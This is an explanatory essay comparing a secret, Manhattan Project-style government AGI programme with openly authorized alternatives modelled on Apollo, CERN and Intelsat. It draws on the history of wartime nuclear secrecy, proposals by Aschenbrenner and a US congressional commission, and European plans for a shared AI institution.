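# Publicly authorized science megaprojects as open alternatives to a classified AGI programme

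## What makes a state technology programme open or secret

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for it. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime U.S. programme that built the atomic bomb. Chessen and Martell (2025) answered in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that a national programme would do better to follow Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon under public laws and public budgets. Others want no government project of either kind.

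The nuclear comparison is more common. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that it has won out over more than fifty competing analogies, and notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. People use the labels loosely, though. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, with an order published openly in the Federal Register. The order compares the task in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. Scientific American used the headline *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*, and McKenzie (2025) reported that members of the administration were comparing the mission's scale to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

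At the end of 2026, companies build the leading AI models. The Trump administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates for safety controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No government is publicly known to run an AGI project. The US government's web page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* features the Genesis Mission and schemes for schools, and in October Ackerman (2026) was still calling for a state takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

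### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ. The commission defined it as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use AGI for broad systems at or above human level in every cognitive domain, and superintelligence for AI that greatly surpasses the best humans in all of them. The commission's definition overlaps with both. The US government has since made the terminology more confusing. Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The "Super Intelligence Force" he announced days later, which CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026),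 therefore need not involve superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model and needs only computers to run it. A technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military uses; Chessen and Martell cite Apollo's advances in guidance and propulsion as examples. A megaproject is a single organized effort that costs billions of dollars, runs for years and aims at a stated goal.

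In the United States a public programme normally rests on two kinds of law. An authorization sets the programme up and fixes what it may do. An appropriation, which Congress usually passes afresh each year, gives it money, and Congress can authorize a programme and then starve it. The commission is a small example. Congress created it in October 2000 through a defence authorization act. For the 2024 report it held six public hearings and posted the transcripts; it also took classified briefings, and what it learned there went either into the public report or into a classified annex. (The two kinds of law run together in practice. Congress has changed the commission's rules several times by way of appropriations acts.)

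When officials classify information, they forbid its release because they judge that it would harm national security. Only people with a clearance and a need for the information may see it. Managers of secret work often add compartmentalization, the rule that workers learn only what their own tasks require. A classified programme is one whose purpose, budget or existence the law keeps secret from the public and most legislators.

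A state can hide a programme's existence, so the lack of news about a government AGI project is weak evidence that there is none. Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that a secret American or Chinese project would presumably have set off persistent rumours, given how openly AI researchers then worked. The leading companies publish much less now, so a lack of rumours is weaker evidence than it was then.

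### Four things that can be open or closed

Chessen and Martell describe the Manhattan Project as classified, military-led and aimed at a single use, and Apollo as public, civilian-led and spread across the whole of society. These characteristics can vary independently. For example, an air force can run a programme that Congress debates publicly every year. Secrecy can also be partial, because a government can decide separately whether to disclose a programme's legal authority, budget, milestones and results. Each of these decisions has different drawbacks.

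Legal authority is open when a law that anyone can read names the goal and the responsible body, and a legislature has debated that law. Elected members can then refuse the programme before it starts. Open authority also requires enough votes to pass the law, and it reveals to rivals that a programme has begun. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, any contested AI law in the Congress elected in November 2026 would need 60 of 100 Senate votes to get past a filibuster and, if the president vetoes it, 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

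A budget is open when the sum appears in a published appropriation. Legislators can then see the sum and cut it. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator whose cost had risen to $12 billion. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina see the case as a sign of how hard it is to commit such sums in peacetime, especially to projects with no military purpose.

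A public milestone is a goal with a deadline, announced in advance, that outsiders can check. Apollo's was unusually clear, because anyone with a television could tell whether Americans had landed on the Moon before 1970. AGI has no comparably clear milestone. Martin and Halina point out that everyone at the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded after the first test explosion, whereas researchers do not agree on how they would recognise genuine AGI. Even if Congress set a legal deadline for AGI, the public might not be able to tell whether the programme had met it. Public milestones for an AGI programme would probably have to be narrower, such as passing a named test or finishing a data centre.

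Results are open when the programme publishes its designs, data or findings. A government could make only some of an AI programme's results open, for example by publishing its findings on how to make models safe but keeping the training methods and weights secret.

The table rates four megaprojects on these scales: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project (the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA) and CERN (the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva). The ratings are rough judgements about each project in its working years.

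| Programme | Legal authority | Budget | Milestones | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Secret | Secret | Secret | Mostly secret |
| Apollo | Open | Open | Open | Mostly open |
| Human Genome Project | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| CERN | Open | Open | Per machine | Open |

A programme can be open in some respects and secret in others. Only the Human Genome Project has the same answer in every column of the table. The Manhattan Project's last cell is "mostly" because, as Martin and Halina note, the government classified the answers to the problems of weapon design while physicists published the basic research before and after the war. Apollo's is "mostly" because some of its rocket and guidance work was also useful for missiles. CERN has no end point to announce, so it sets dates for each accelerator.

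None of the four rows shows the usual arrangement for modern weapons, in which the law and the money are public and the engineering is secret. For example, Levin and Maas cite the public projection of the F-35 fighter's cost, around $16 billion a year over a 60-year life, but the details of its stealth technology are secret. Such a programme is partly classified but also publicly authorized, a term that covers any programme whose goal, responsible body and budget are set out in open law after debate in a legislature. The opposite of a classified programme is therefore a publicly authorized one, which may still publish very little.

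The secrecy that critics attack in the original proposal comes mostly from its name. The commission's recommendation does not mention secrecy, and it asks Congress to establish and fund the programme, which Congress ordinarily does by open law. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission stressed partnership with companies and gave no specific investment strategy. A partly classified programme would fit the recommendation as well as a fully classified one.

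### What an argument from analogy needs

Martin and Halina warn that anyone who invokes the Manhattan Project or Apollo borrows the authority of a famous success, and should have to justify doing so. The argument is that a new programme would share certain features with an earlier one, so it should have the same outcome. For that to follow, the shared features must include whatever caused the earlier success. Being at the same altitude as Los Alamos, the remote mesa where the bomb's designers worked, would be an irrelevant likeness. The new programme must also not differ in some way that would prevent the same outcome.

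Martin and Halina attribute the bomb to five causes. The basic physics was done before the project began, and the remaining problem was narrow and well defined. Refugees from Europe had brought an unusually large share of the world's experts to one country. Money was nearly unlimited, and fear of a German bomb drove the work. Levin and Maas consider massive funding and strategic urgency the essential similarities between the bomb project and a future AGI effort.

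Both accounts leave the role of secrecy uncertain. Martin and Halina count the "draconian secrecy regime" among the measures the Manhattan Project needed, but mainly as part of how the state gathered its experts and kept them working toward one goal. Levin and Maas think an AGI project could do without a secluded site, though one form they imagine for it is secret support for private companies. Neither paper shows that hiding the Manhattan Project from Congress and the public made the bomb arrive sooner, though it may have. Anyone who wants to apply the same secrecy to AGI has to argue for it separately, since the role of money and physics in building the bomb doesn't show that secrecy helped.

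People who cite Apollo as a case for openness also need to show that openness contributed to its success. Levin and Maas estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP) at their peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) groups both with the Human Genome Project as "moonshots" because each had a clear goal. If money, urgency and a clear goal explain both successes, then neither is evidence for or against publishing.

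The Human Genome Project and CERN published most freely of the four programmes, but they also had the lowest strategic stakes. Levin and Maas put the Genome Project at about $400 million a year in 2020 money, and the construction of CERN's largest accelerator at about $475 million a year. Each figure is less than a hundredth of the Apollo scale, and neither programme had comparable geopolitical urgency. Publication may have helped them succeed, but states may also allow it only when little is at risk, and four cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

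An analogy can also fail because of timing. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody could yet break the problem into pieces for engineers to work on. Their example from AI is the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 1983 to 1993. It spent about $100 million a year pursuing what they would now call AGI. On their reading it started too early, in which case neither openness nor secrecy could have made it succeed.

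Older papers are out of date on whether AGI is still at that stage. Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that nobody understood the principles of intelligence and that no single AI project had funding close to the Manhattan Project's. Barnett and Scher reported in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that companies were openly aiming to build systems that exceed human performance, and that many experts expected success within a few years. Chessen and Martell thought training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027, which is also their figure for a year of Apollo-scale spending today. Martin and Halina's list of causes is still useful, but their assessment of AI needs to be redone.

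The Manhattan Project succeeded if its aim was a working bomb. Martin and Halina doubt that it succeeded at managing the bomb, because many of its scientists opposed using it on civilians and some foresaw the arms race, but they prevented neither. A government that copies the project for its speed should expect some of the same problems.

### Where the positions part

People who want a classified programme, a publicly authorized one or none at all disagree about six questions of fact and judgement, including whether secrecy makes a programme faster. Secrecy spares a programme years of public argument, but compartmentalization stops its engineers from learning from one another, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

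The value of publishing is also disputed. Chessen and Martell hold that national power comes more from spreading a technology through the economy than from inventing it first, and that trying to keep knowledge of AGI secret would probably fail and slow American progress. The counterargument is that a technology that spreads at home will also spread abroad. Several countries split the costs of the Genome Project and of CERN's accelerator, and such sharing is easier when no partner expects to gain a military lead from the results.

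Oversight of secrets matters most to people who favour a partly classified programme. Whether such a programme is still public depends on whether a few legislators with security clearance can supervise work that their colleagues and voters never see.

Theft of model weights may undo a state's choice to keep an AGI programme secret. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that preventing determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China's government is already stealing weights from American companies, though this is not established. If he is right, secrecy is keeping the weights from the American public but not from the government it was meant to exclude.

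Openness also affects how rivals respond. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors oppose a Manhattan-style push because they fear it would backfire (Fortune, 2025). Chessen and Martell believe that presenting the work as peaceful science would lower the risk of conflict. Barnett and Scher, who want an international halt, rate the risk of war as high under a US national project and moderate if companies continue much as they do now. Published budgets and milestones could calm a rival that had feared worse, but they could equally show that rival how far behind it was and how long it had left to act.

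## The case for a classified AGI programme

The best-known argument for an AGI project run with the national security agencies is *The Project*, a chapter of the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He mainly argued that the US government could be expected to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not that was a good idea, but he also gave reasons to want one.

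### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's case starts with military power. He expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI and thinks it will probably make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. A lead of a few months could then decide a war. He accepts that AGI is dual-use, but argues that nuclear technology was too, and considers AGI "more like nukes than the internet". Civilian products would come later, much as Boeing built bombers with the military before it used the technology for the 707 airliner.

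If AGI decides wars, hostile states will try hard to steal it. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, even if it tries. Researchers would have to accept extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and to work in a SCIF, a room built to prevent eavesdropping. The state would have to guard the data centres. He thinks security alone is almost enough to make a government project necessary. It is also the only part of his argument that clearly calls for secrecy, because the rest supports government control, which a state could exercise in public.

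Another part of the case concerns who would command superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a company that had it might be able to overthrow the government, and he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. To people who fear the government more, he replies that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that the country prevents this through courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, rather than by giving companies nuclear weapons of their own.

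But nuclear command is an awkward model for this. Gibbons points out that the US president alone can order a nuclear launch. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this sole authority, according to polls, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit it. Moving AGI from a chief executive to a president could still leave it under one person's command. Courts and legislators can restrain a president only over matters they know about, so this part of the argument gets weaker as the programme gets more secret.

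Aschenbrenner's other domestic reason is safety. He argues that competing companies will be tempted to skip precautions, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to make its systems safe. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow once the situation changes every week, though he isn't confident that a government project would be competent. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project but accept that it could impose safeguards centrally. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high if companies carry on as they do now, but they rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases.

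There is some evidence that companies can at least discuss slowing down without a merger. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Agreeing with an essay is much easier than delaying a product, so this only slightly weakens Aschenbrenner's argument.

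The project he describes would differ from the original in an important way. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, or to work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would vote trillions of dollars for chips and power. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner recalls that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and adds: "We probably shouldn't repeat that here". He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He seems to want an informed Congress and closely guarded research. If Congress also voted the money openly, his project would be partly classified, and it would count as publicly authorized. (He is less open about alliances. One of his models for a coalition of democracies is the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact between Roosevelt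 and Churchill to pool their work on nuclear weapons.)

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the forecasts in May 2026. Most of those about technology had come true or had evidence in their favour. Most of the political ones had not: the companies had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions and no coalition had formed, though some of the deadlines run to 2027 or 2028. This fits *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, which finds Aschenbrenner's technical and military premises believable but denies that a government takeover must follow. The forecasting record is little evidence of whether a takeover would be wise. Ackerman, who wants one, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't hold. But that is an argument about who should own AI, and a state could nationalize the companies without classifying anything.

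### The commission's proposal

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for money and priority for an AGI programme, which comes first in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). One of its two specific requests to Congress for the programme is broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. A company could then build for several years with less worry about each annual budget, but this would weaken Congress's yearly chance to reconsider, even if every contract were public.

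The other is a "DX" rating, the higher of two ratings under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the government can use to make suppliers fill defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. A supplier of chips or generators would have to serve the AGI project before commercial buyers and most military programmes.

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power, especially where the first mover gains a lasting advantage. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, made a similar argument from history to Reuters (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). President Trump made the point more briefly in September 2026: "Whoever wins AI wins."

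The chapter describes the two countries as "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies as a whole, but it found the United States ahead in AI models and computing power. The commission's 2026 report still found a significant gap in computing power, mainly because of American export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). These findings support guarding the lead more than they support a crash programme, because a country that is ahead has more to lose from theft and can better tolerate some delay.

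Commissioner Michael Kuiken answered the point about the lead in a February 2025 interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese, which doesn't address the possibility that nobody could control it. He was evidently more interested in contracts than in secrecy, since he described both the Manhattan Project and Apollo as contracts with industry. He said the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

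Later restatements are harder to interpret. The eighth item in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) refers readers to a classified annex on "advanced technology competition" with China, and outsiders can't tell whether the annex concerns AGI. In the same list, the commission asks Congress to adopt a public goal for quantum computing, "Quantum First" by 2030, and presumes that China is probably hiding its most advanced work in that field. So the commission was willing to announce a deadline in a race with obvious military stakes.

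*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centres depend on foreign supply chains, so a national project that used existing components could install Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices in its own buildings. Classifying the project would not remove this risk, and moving production home would take years.

The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("Artificial intelligence is not the new 'Manhattan Project'"), objects to the analogy on other grounds. He considers the Manhattan Project a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas the main actors in AI are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. He cites an estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of it went to contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed so the money would continue. Companies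 with multiyear AGI contracts would have the same incentive, and secrecy would make their warnings about China harder to check.

### How Roosevelt's government hid the bomb

The American bomb effort started slowly. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted the warning letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Officials formed a committee, but Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In 1941 the committee at first ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only that December. Szilard believed official slowness had delayed the work by at least a year. Aschenbrenner uses this history to argue that an AGI project should start early. The final acceleration followed the British findings, and secrecy played no obvious part in it.

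*We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how the Manhattan Project kept its funding secret. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending a request before an appropriations committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy". Roosevelt therefore paid for the early work from special discretionary funds. Bush estimated the cost at $400 million, which he admitted was "a serious figure". The project ultimately cost about $2 billion.

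Several members of Congress noticed that something was consuming scarce labour and materials, and officials sent them away. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to raise the matter on the House floor unless someone told him the secret, but eventually backed down. By 1944 the project needed more than the president's discretionary funds could supply. That February, Bush and Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed three House leaders, including Speaker Sam Rayburn, and in June they briefed four senators. The leaders got the money approved and kept their colleagues quiet.

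Harry Truman was among the senators officials turned away. In 1943 Stimson asked him to drop his inquiries into the plant at Hanford, in Washington state, and he did, although he had learned that it had something to do with a secret weapon. Nobody briefed him when he became vice president in January 1945. Stimson mentioned a powerful new explosive to him on 12 April, the day Roosevelt died, and gave him a full account on 25 April. The air force dropped the first bomb on Japan less than four months after he became president. Access depended on the president's trust rather than on office, and Truman's predecessor as vice president, Henry Wallace, had known since 1941 because Roosevelt chose to include him.

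General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, insisted on compartmentalization. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what it was for. Operators at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, adjusted dials on uranium-separation machines without knowing that uranium was involved.

Los Alamos was closed to the outside world, but its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss the whole problem at a regular colloquium. Richard Feynman later recalled that the young soldiers who ran the laboratory's calculating machines worked much faster after he got permission to tell them what the calculations were for.

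Wellerstein's figures show why both systems could exist in one project. The plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge took around 80 per cent of the money, and Los Alamos about 4 per cent. Strict compartmentalization probably did the least harm in the plants, where most jobs were routine. An AGI programme might divide in a similar way, with large crews building data centres and a small group designing the models. Compartmentalizing the design group would do much more harm, because researchers often need results from colleagues working on other parts of the system.

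### Whether secrecy helped

Szilard told Congress in 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb. He complained that people who each knew something about uranium-235, the form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb, had been unable to combine what they knew. He was not a neutral witness, since he had fought with Groves for years and Groves had tried to have him interned. He also estimated that slow officials had delayed the work by a year, but the two delays partly overlap, so they can't simply be added. Still, his criticism of compartmentalization is supported by what happened at Los Alamos, where the project's managers relaxed it when they most needed new ideas.

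Szilard supported secrecy in some cases. Before the war he begged other physicists to keep their results from Germany, and in 1940 Fermi reluctantly withheld measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists relied on a misleading measurement of their own and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference the withholding made, but it is still the best evidence in the bomb's history that hiding a technical result can slow a rival. It happened before the Manhattan Project existed and required no concealment from Congress.

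The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked less well against foreign spies. Wellerstein notes that Soviet agents penetrated the project deeply. He attributes the Axis powers' ignorance of it largely to their lack of working intelligence networks in the United States, since they missed several prominent leaks. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view could reasonably reply that this shows a need for better security in the laboratories. But it gives no reason to keep legislators uninformed, since the project excluded most of Congress throughout and the Soviets still obtained its designs.

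Wellerstein also argues that secrecy hid the bomb's growing cost. Nobody had to explain to a full committee why $400 million had become $2 billion. Secrecy may not have caused the increase, since public projects such as the Superconducting Super Collider also overrun their budgets. A supporter of classification could reply that Congress cancelled the collider and might have cancelled the bomb too. But secrecy also protects bad programmes from legislators who would be right to cancel them, and in 1943 nobody knew for certain whether the bomb programme was a good one.

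The change of purpose is a more serious objection. Scientists began the work because they feared a German bomb, and they saw their own as a deterrent. Germany explored the idea but never committed the resources. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany had no bomb, but the project continued. According to Wellerstein, its leaders came to assume, mostly without question, that they would use the first bombs, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy on the bomb. A group of scientists at the University of Chicago tried to start a discussion about its use near the end, but nobody in power took their proposals seriously.

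Secrecy was only one reason for that, since a public debate about targets would have warned Japan, and governments at war often confine such decisions to a few people. But the project had lost its original justification, and almost nobody outside it could say so. The same could happen with AGI. Aschenbrenner wants superintelligence first for defence, but he also expects the United States to use it to enforce a non-proliferation regime on other countries. A programme that Congress funded to prevent a Chinese lead could take on that second aim without a vote if few members knew what it was doing.

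### The secret programmes that failed

The Manhattan Project is famous because it worked, but not every secret weapons programme succeeds. The Pentagon developed the US Navy's A-12 stealth attack aircraft as a special-access programme, so even people with a security clearance needed separate permission to learn about it. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 was on course. Within weeks the contractors admitted that they would miss the schedule and exceed the agreed price. Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, after the government had spent billions of dollars and received no aircraft.

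Future Imagery Architecture was a plan for a new generation of spy satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs US spy satellites, gave the main contract to Boeing in 1999, although Boeing had never built that kind of optical spy satellite. Officials cancelled the optical part in 2005 after costs rose by billions of dollars. In both cases, the few people with access either failed to see the trouble early or didn't act on it.

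Defenders of secret work can point to successes besides the atomic bomb. Lockheed secretly built the U-2 spy plane for the Central Intelligence Agency, and it first flew in August 1955, about eight months after the agency approved it. But the U-2 also had a small team and a narrow technical goal, which would probably have helped an open programme too. Large public programmes also fail, so the failures of the A-12 and the satellites don't show that secrecy makes failure more likely. Showing that would require comparing the success rates of secret and open programmes, but governments don't publish a full list of the secret ones, and some failures may still be classified. For the same reason, outsiders can't check whether the Manhattan Project is typical of what secret programmes achieve.

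Wellerstein thinks the only good reason for another Manhattan Project would be a threat comparable to the feared Nazi bomb, and Aschenbrenner believes that a Chinese lead in superintelligence would be such a threat. The fear of a Nazi bomb was reasonable in 1942 but turned out to be mistaken, and a government that starts an AGI project out of fear of China may be equally mistaken. If it classifies its evidence about China's progress along with the research, few people outside the programme will be able to find the error.

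## The case for a publicly authorized AGI programme

The main proposals for a public programme are modelled on Apollo, CERN and Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. They differ on who should pay and who should decide, and some of the proposed programmes might never build AGI.

### The Apollo model

Chessen led AI strategy at the US State Department, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They accept that AGI matters for defence, but they object to organising a national effort around a single military use when the technology will have many other uses.

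Proponents of a publicly authorized programme start from public trust. They argue that people adopt a technology when they understand its risks and think the benefits are greater. When trust fails, governments over-regulate and few people use the technology. They cite American nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in 70 years but lost public confidence because people associated it with the bomb and feared radiation. They expect a secret military project to make the public lose confidence in AI too. The example supports only part of this argument, because Congress authorized civilian nuclear power in open law and the public still came to distrust it.

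The second part of their case is that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, an idea they take from the scholar Jeffrey Ding. They would therefore teach people to use AI and set up advice centres for small businesses, modelled on the agricultural extension offices that serve American farmers. They also doubt that the United States would win a race to build data centres and power stations, because China is good at construction on that scale. It planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, and its power generation grows by five times as much each year as America's. (They concede that export controls give the United States a clear advantage in computing power.)

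Diplomacy comes last. Their hope that presenting AGI as peaceful science would lower the risk of conflict depends on whether China believes the description.

The programme would have seven aims. It would spread AI through the economy and develop civilian applications with measurable benefits in fields such as education and health care. It would fund research into alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, in case China finds a better design first. It would also fund safety and security research, collect national-scale data (including records of how experts solve problems), expand electricity production and conduct AGI diplomacy with China.

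Of the proposal's aims, only the research into alternative designs comes close to building AGI. The others mostly concern adoption, energy, data and safety, and companies would presumably keep training the largest models. The proposal is therefore not a direct replacement for a secret AGI project. A president could start both in the same year, much as the United States ran Apollo and secret spy satellite programmes at the same time in the 1960s. The proposal would also do little to produce the lead of a few months that Aschenbrenner believes could decide a war.

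Chessen and Martell also leave much of the public side unspecified. In their plan, the federal government would provide the basic funding, but they name no responsible agency, budget or rule about what the programme would publish.

### CERN for AI

CERN lets governments share the cost of machines that few of them would build alone, and several people have proposed something similar for AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said around the Davos meeting in January 2026 that he sometimes talks about setting up an international equivalent for AI. He wants a rigorous scientific approach to the final steps towards AGI, so his version would presumably build AGI. The idea is more an aspiration than a plan, and it leaves open who would pay and who would vote. Hassabis also said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would not help unless the rest of the world agreed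 to minimum standards.

By July, Hassabis had a more modest proposal. Semafor reported that he wanted a US standards body to receive new models 30 days before launch, and the leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. He hopes this will lead to international standards, though ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why China would listen to an American body. Congress could authorize such a body in open law, but it would supervise companies without building anything itself.

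A much fuller version comes from Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes a civilian collaboration that would start with a few companies and countries and proceed in four steps:

1. Members design highly secure chips and data centres together.
2. They pool their safety research and agree on how to proceed safely.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and technical secrets to take AI well beyond human level.
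4. They distribute the benefits around the world, including weaker versions of the models.

This project would build AGI and then go further. (Brundage himself avoids the term, because he thinks it suggests a sharper before and after than there will be.)

Members would contribute computing power as well as money. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its commitment to 3 per cent. Contracts could take effect only once enough members had signed. Brundage wants to concentrate the computing power but share control over it. He does not settle the voting rules, but he suggests public input on how the AI should behave and letting randomly chosen people make some decisions. Ideally, the United States would lead from the start, and he hopes every country, including China, would eventually join.

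Security comes first in this plan because thieves could otherwise take what the members pool. Once the project was far ahead, its lead would allow it to slow down for safety. But Brundage expects progress to speed up at the third step, when members pool their resources. A rival outside the project would see it speed up before it slowed down, and the members would have to trust each other to slow down later. He thinks the biggest obstacle to support for a CERN for AI has been the lack of a detailed plan that suits the interests of companies and countries, and he offers his own as a sketch of one. For example, companies might join because governments could otherwise regulate them out of existence or nationalize them, and developing countries might join because they fear missing the benefits.

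### The European version

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has designed a CERN for AI centred on the European Union. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated that it would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. About €25 billion would go on data centres with roughly 200,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institution funded by the EU, member governments and companies, which could later earn more money by licensing its models. European countries and Canada would found it. A board of their political representatives would control strategy but stay out of daily operations, with votes partly weighted by contribution. Companies would only advise.

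The Centre's rule for publication is openness where responsible and security where necessary. Most research would belong to a lower tier that outsiders could share, while an upper tier would hold the most dangerous models and some defensive work, such as automated cybersecurity. The institution would publish its models' weights at first, license them to approved companies as the models became more dangerous, and eventually keep them and let customers use the models only through its own computers. Petropoulos and colleagues want secrecy to be the exception and say that hiding information without a clear security reason could be grounds for ending a research programme.

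If the models kept improving, this rule would move more of the work into the upper tier, so an institution that published nearly everything in its first year might publish little by the time it came near AGI. Petropoulos and colleagues partly foresee this and propose agreeing in advance on the capability levels at which to add security clearances, stricter vetting and more central control.

The institution might never build AGI. Its stated goal is trustworthy general-purpose AI. Juijn and colleagues advise against trying to beat American companies at their current methods, and would spread the money over neglected lines of research. Petropoulos and colleagues want an organisation that could one day work on the world's most advanced systems.

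In 2024 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The schemes the Commission has set up are smaller and more scattered. Its AI Factories give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers. The Commission announced €800 million for this over three years, with a limit of €400 million per factory, which would buy about 5,000 of the 200,000 chips the Centre wants. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €20 billion for a few much larger "gigafactories". That November the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute that supports scientists who use AI. All these schemes have public authority and public budgets, but they mainly supply computing power and money, and none puts a single organisation in charge of building a frontier model.

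### The Intelsat model

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar think the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and CERN miss something, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Their alternative, in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), is an organisation whose members sold telephone and television links. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

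Intelsat and Apollo had the same origin. After the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked how the United States could win the space race. Lyndon Johnson's report recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite system, and Kennedy announced both to Congress in May. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of 15, to build the system with other countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

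Members invested capital, paid for what they used and received a return. They also had free access to the inventions and technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Votes depended on each country's use of the network, which negotiators first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and under the interim rules its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

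However, it needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 per cent between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. Permanent agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

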